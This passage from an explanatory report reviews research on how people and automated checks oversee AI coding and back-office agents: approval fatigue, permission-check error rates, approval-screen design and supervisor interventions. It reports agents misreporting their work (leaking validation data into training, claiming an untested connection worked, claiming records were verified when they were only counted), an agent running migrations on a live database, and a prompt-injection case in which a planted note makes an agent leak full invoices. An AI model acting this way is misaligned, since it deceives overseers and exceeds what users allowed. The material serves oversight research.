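It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from publishing the errors. No comparable group of American lines went without the audits, and several other things changed at the same time. Every line in the 1990 audit was the first of its kind in its city, whereas most later lines were in places with some experience of such lines. Voulgaris found that shorter construction times explained part of the improvement, since forecasters did not have to predict as far ahead.

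The forecast's consequences for the local agency also changed. The American Planning Association's *Ridership Forecasts Should Do More Than Go With the Flow* summarises a later article by Voulgaris, *What Is a Forecast for?* (2020), based on interviews with 13 professionals. In the early years, forecasts mattered for federal funding but had little effect on local planning, so agencies gained by exaggerating. Local planners later began to use the forecasts, and the models became easier for outsiders to inspect. An agency that uses its own forecast to decide how many trains to buy has a reason to want it to be accurate.

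The same summary reports that the average overestimate fell from 66% for six early projects to 7% for six completed between 2015 and 2019. But the four lines in the FTA's data that opened in 2015 fell short of their opening-year forecasts by an average of 37%. With groups this small, the choice of lines can make recent forecasts look excellent or poor.

The clearest link from past results to new forecasts is a second program, STOPS. The FTA used data from the before-and-after studies to adjust it until it reproduced passenger numbers on lines that had already opened. Like reference class forecasting, STOPS draws on past projects, but it also uses details of the new project. Matching old lines doesn't prove that STOPS will predict new ones well. Testing that requires comparing its forecasts with passenger numbers on lines planned with it.

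The FTA also now asks how many people would use a line if it existed today, so forecasters no longer have to predict how the city will grow. In the 2020 audit, 14 lines missed their forecasts by more than 20%, and wrong assumptions about population and jobs contributed to seven of those errors. The change should make forecasts more accurate, but an official who wants to know whether a line will be worth its cost in 20 years still needs a forecast that accounts for growth.

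Environmental forecasts don't have even an imperfect series like this one, because the audits of them differ too much to show a trend. To find out whether predictions about rivers, wildlife or noise have become more accurate, an agency would have to score old and new statements for similar projects by the same standard, using measurements that the proponents did not control.

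## What catches errors in AI plans?

Most agent tasks end within minutes or hours, so researchers can test reviewers of AI agents much faster than they can test reviewers of mines or dams. They can also plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. In the largest such test, people caught 14% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. The company that makes the check ran the test. People did considerably better in smaller studies with other tasks.

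Few of these tests cover a whole plan. Most cover either a single action the agent is about to take or work it has already finished. In both cases, the reviewer has more evidence than someone reading a plan in advance.

### How developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits before work began, drafted plans with the agent, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

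Reviewing the results was laborious. The developers had to read large amounts of code they hadn't written, and read it again after every correction. To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

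A plan is a forecast, so it doesn't show whether the agent departed from it halfway through the work. Yet one developer said of reviewing an agent's work, "I just look at the plan". This is like judging the water below a mine by reading the mine's impact statement. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed, but different models often make the same mistakes.

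Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They also found that people check less when they trust the agent or are short of time. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired, and want users to be able to say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. An agent that receives only a "no" to a command may look for another way to do the same thing.

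### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. The difference suggests that people read plans more closely than single commands. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

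According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of them the same cases, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who lets an agent run a setup script approves whatever the script contains.

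A 97% approval rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that nearly everything they review is safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. The automated check, a model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937.

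| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% that the check stopped alone. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the check allowed, but they refused only six. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

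The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so an engineer protecting a company's data would probably do better. The testers' attention also seems to have faded, as they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked quickly may also have reached more requests and so made up more of the late-session data.

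*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this problem gets worse over time because supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator must still take over in rare and difficult cases. The paper also argues that if developers train agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

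One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The decline in the testers' refusal rate supports Mitchell and colleagues' point about attention. The evidence for their point about skill is less direct, because some of it comes from studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They propose remedies including breaks, reviewers who don't benefit from approval, and planted errors to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention.

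### What the approval screen shows

A more informative approval request might help reviewers catch errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

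Each of 80 volunteers judged six harmless and six harmful requests, using one of four screens.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
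| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen stated the combined effect in plain words, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and linked this statement to the log events that supported it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence added about 8 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens.

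The statements in this experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the program that generates them from the log detected 89% of 120 violations, so in ordinary use about one harmful request in nine would come without a warning. Because the statements are based on the log rather than the agent's own account, they are more trustworthy than a forecast the agent writes itself.

Letting people set rules in advance worked less well than reviewing every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who set standing rules stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved every action and about 54% for a model that reviewed every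 action. The rules failed mainly because people seldom made a firm decision in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

People stopped 45% of harmful requests with the plainest screen when half the requests were harmful, and about 60% when seven of 18 were. In Anthropic's test, which had a single dangerous command in a long session, people stopped 14%. The tasks and participants differed, but the results are consistent with reviewers relaxing when almost everything they see is safe. Real requests are mostly safe, so experiments that mix in many harmful ones probably overstate how well people do. Planting errors would help keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare.

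### A model that never reads the agent's explanation

The automated check in Claude Code can mistakenly block harmless actions or allow harmful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for an earlier version. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Unwanted actions missed (of 52) |
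|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but missed more unwanted actions. The 52 unwanted actions were real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 7% to 27%. Employees had refused or later reported these actions, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

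In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the model overwrite the project's history.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed these partly so that the agent could not persuade the check to approve something. When Anthropic put them back, the check did worse on the unwanted actions.

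This is awkward for plan review because a consequence forecast is the kind of comment that Anthropic removed. A reviewer can't ignore the forecast completely, but can judge the proposed steps before reading it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment with paid testers gives little reason to rely on someone clicking through requests, but it doesn't show how well an expert would do with an hour to examine one important change.

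### Stepping in before an irreversible action

Blocking a bad action doesn't necessarily save the task. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether a supervising model could get a failing agent back on course. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the work so far and could replace the action with another. It could replace only one action per task and didn't know whether the agent was going to fail.

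To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the supervisor intervened. They then let the same agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The difference in success rates shows what the intervention achieved, without crediting the supervisor when the agent would have recovered anyway.

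Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Gain in success on failing runs | Stepped in on good runs | Change in success on good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0 |
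| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0 |

The supervisors missed at most three of the 62 failing runs. Intervening was much easier than choosing the right correction. Even with the best supervisor, about half of the failing runs still failed. Needless interventions did no measurable harm on average, because the agents usually went on to finish the task. They could do more harm elsewhere, such as halfway through moving a live database.

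An intervention can also make things worse. In a related test, models read the full record of a failed run and proposed one correction. One model's correction changed a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five replays, although it had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action.

All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, while a stronger fourth agent produced 18 of the 25 good runs. The supervisors might therefore have recognised an agent's style instead of its mistake. Canale and Soulis checked this with six more good runs from the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' good runs and 18% of the stronger agent's. If they had been judging by style, the weaker agents' rate should have been higher.

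In ordinary use, good runs would be much more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks would fail without intervention. At the rates in the table, Gemini would intervene in about 48 of those and 76 of the 950 good ones. These 124 interventions, most of them needless, would rescue about 23 tasks. GPT-6 Luna would intervene 354 times and rescue about 16. These figures are rough because the false alarm rates are based on only 25 runs.

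A model that explains failures well may still be poor at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could read all of it, but by 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. During live supervision, it often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. Three other models showed no clear gap between the two roles. A company choosing a supervisor should therefore test it on live decisions rather than on its explanations of past failures.

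### Checking the agent's report against the record

A reviewer can also compare what an agent reports with what it did. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a review system for the coding agent Codex that does this at three points:

1. Before the work, it looks for important choices that the plan or the user's request leaves open.
2. When the agent changes its approach, it checks whether the change needs more testing or the user's approval.
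3. At the end, it checks whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions.

The system was tested on five research tasks adapted from real problems. Without it, Codex disclosed the main problem in none of them. In one, it had added examples derived from the validation data to the training data, so the model's score rose without a real improvement. In another, it reported that a connection to an outside service worked, but the log showed only a stored reply from an earlier request. In a third, the new method beat the old one after getting a different search budget. With the system, Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks. These five chosen cases show that the system can help, but not how often.

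In a larger test, Sun and colleagues built three sets of 100 software examples and gave them to eight models. The models had to find important decisions and the evidence for them, working either from the original files and logs or with a program that groups related evidence and links it to its source. The program doesn't use a language model. The table shows the eight models' average scores, where 1 is perfect.

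| What the model had to find | Decision, original record | Decision, organised record | Evidence, original record | Evidence, organised record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the instructions left open | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Changes that broke the instructions but passed the tests | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Decisions that a real user later objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

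Organising the record helped the models find the evidence more than it helped them understand the decision. Even then, their scores were far from perfect. The second row also shows why passing tests is weak proof, since every change in that set passed the existing tests.

Three of the models found at least one correct piece of evidence for 67% of user objections when the original records were shortest, but for only 42% when they were longest. With the organised version of the longest records, the figure was about 53%. A reviewer who receives a complete log may therefore still miss the relevant evidence.

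### A review form for moving a customer database

Anthropic's internal list of incidents includes one in which an agent tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a live database. The form below shows how a reviewer could examine a planned migration. In this invented case, an agent proposes to copy a shop's 400,000 customer records to a new database, switch the website over and delete the old database, and it promises "minimal disruption".

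The last column says whether anyone has measured what each item contributes, even if the result was disappointing.

| Item | Entry for this task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable predictions | All 400,000 records arrive unchanged, and the shop is offline for at most 10 minutes. Chance of both: 95% | Untested |
| 2. Forecast without the safeguards | Without the backup, a 2% chance of permanently losing records | Tested only on human projects |
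| 3. Record of similar tasks | 15 of 19 earlier moves met both predictions, and time offline was 0.8 to 4 times the forecast | Tested only on human projects |
| 4. Search for omitted effects by a separate reviewer | The new database sends a welcome email for every record it receives | Tested on AI, but on finished code |
| 5. Comparison with the logs | The agent reports that it verified every record, but the log shows that it only counted them | Tested on AI |

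**Measurable predictions.** The form asks for figures that someone can check instead of phrases like "minimal disruption." The audits of impact statements didn't test whether asking for precise forecasts makes them more accurate. The check must also be precise enough to find small errors. If copying damages one record in 1,000, counting the records won't reveal it, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no damaged ones. Software can compare all 400,000 copied records with the originals.

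**Forecasting without the safeguards.** The agent expects no permanent loss because the shop has a backup. At the American metal mines, forecasts that relied on mitigation were less informative than those that didn't. The reviewer therefore asks whether anyone has restored this backup. If one in ten restorations fails, the chance of permanent loss is 0.2%, not zero. Keeping the old database for another month would reduce that chance and costs little.

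A reviewer can check the agent's forecasts against a record of similar tasks. The agent gives itself a 95% chance of meeting both predictions, but only 79% of the 19 earlier moves met both. The standard error is about 9 points, so the reviewer should start with an estimate near 79% and ask what makes this move easier. Applying the range of past errors to the forecast of 10 minutes offline gives 8 to 40 minutes, which should hold about nine times in ten if this move is like the others. Road and rail planners have used such records, but the agents that overestimated their success on software tasks had none.

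**Search for omitted effects.** The second reviewer gets the task, the proposed steps and a list of the systems connected to the database, but not the agent's forecast. The reviewer lists the likely effects, then compares them with the forecast and finds that it omitted the 400,000 welcome emails. The closest tests on AI are Sun and colleagues' search for behaviour that the instructions left open and the experiment in which agents were told to look for bugs. Both used finished code. For plans, the nearest evidence is from the Dutch commission that found gaps in most environmental statements. The reviewer should ideally be a person who knows the shop, since a second model may overlook the same effects as the first.

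The agent does a trial run on a copy of the database with outgoing email turned off. The reviewer then compares the agent's report with a log that the agent cannot edit, which includes any failed attempts the report leaves out. Here the log shows that the agent never compared the contents of the records, so the reviewer tells the agent to compare them. A supervisor checks once more before the agent deletes the old database, because that is the only step that is hard to undo.

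Nobody has tested the form as a whole. Filling it in for every command would take too long, so a company might use it only for tasks that could destroy data or affect customers. If the real move keeps the shop offline for 25 minutes, the reviewer records that beside the 10-minute forecast, and the next agent's plan is compared with 20 earlier moves instead of 19.
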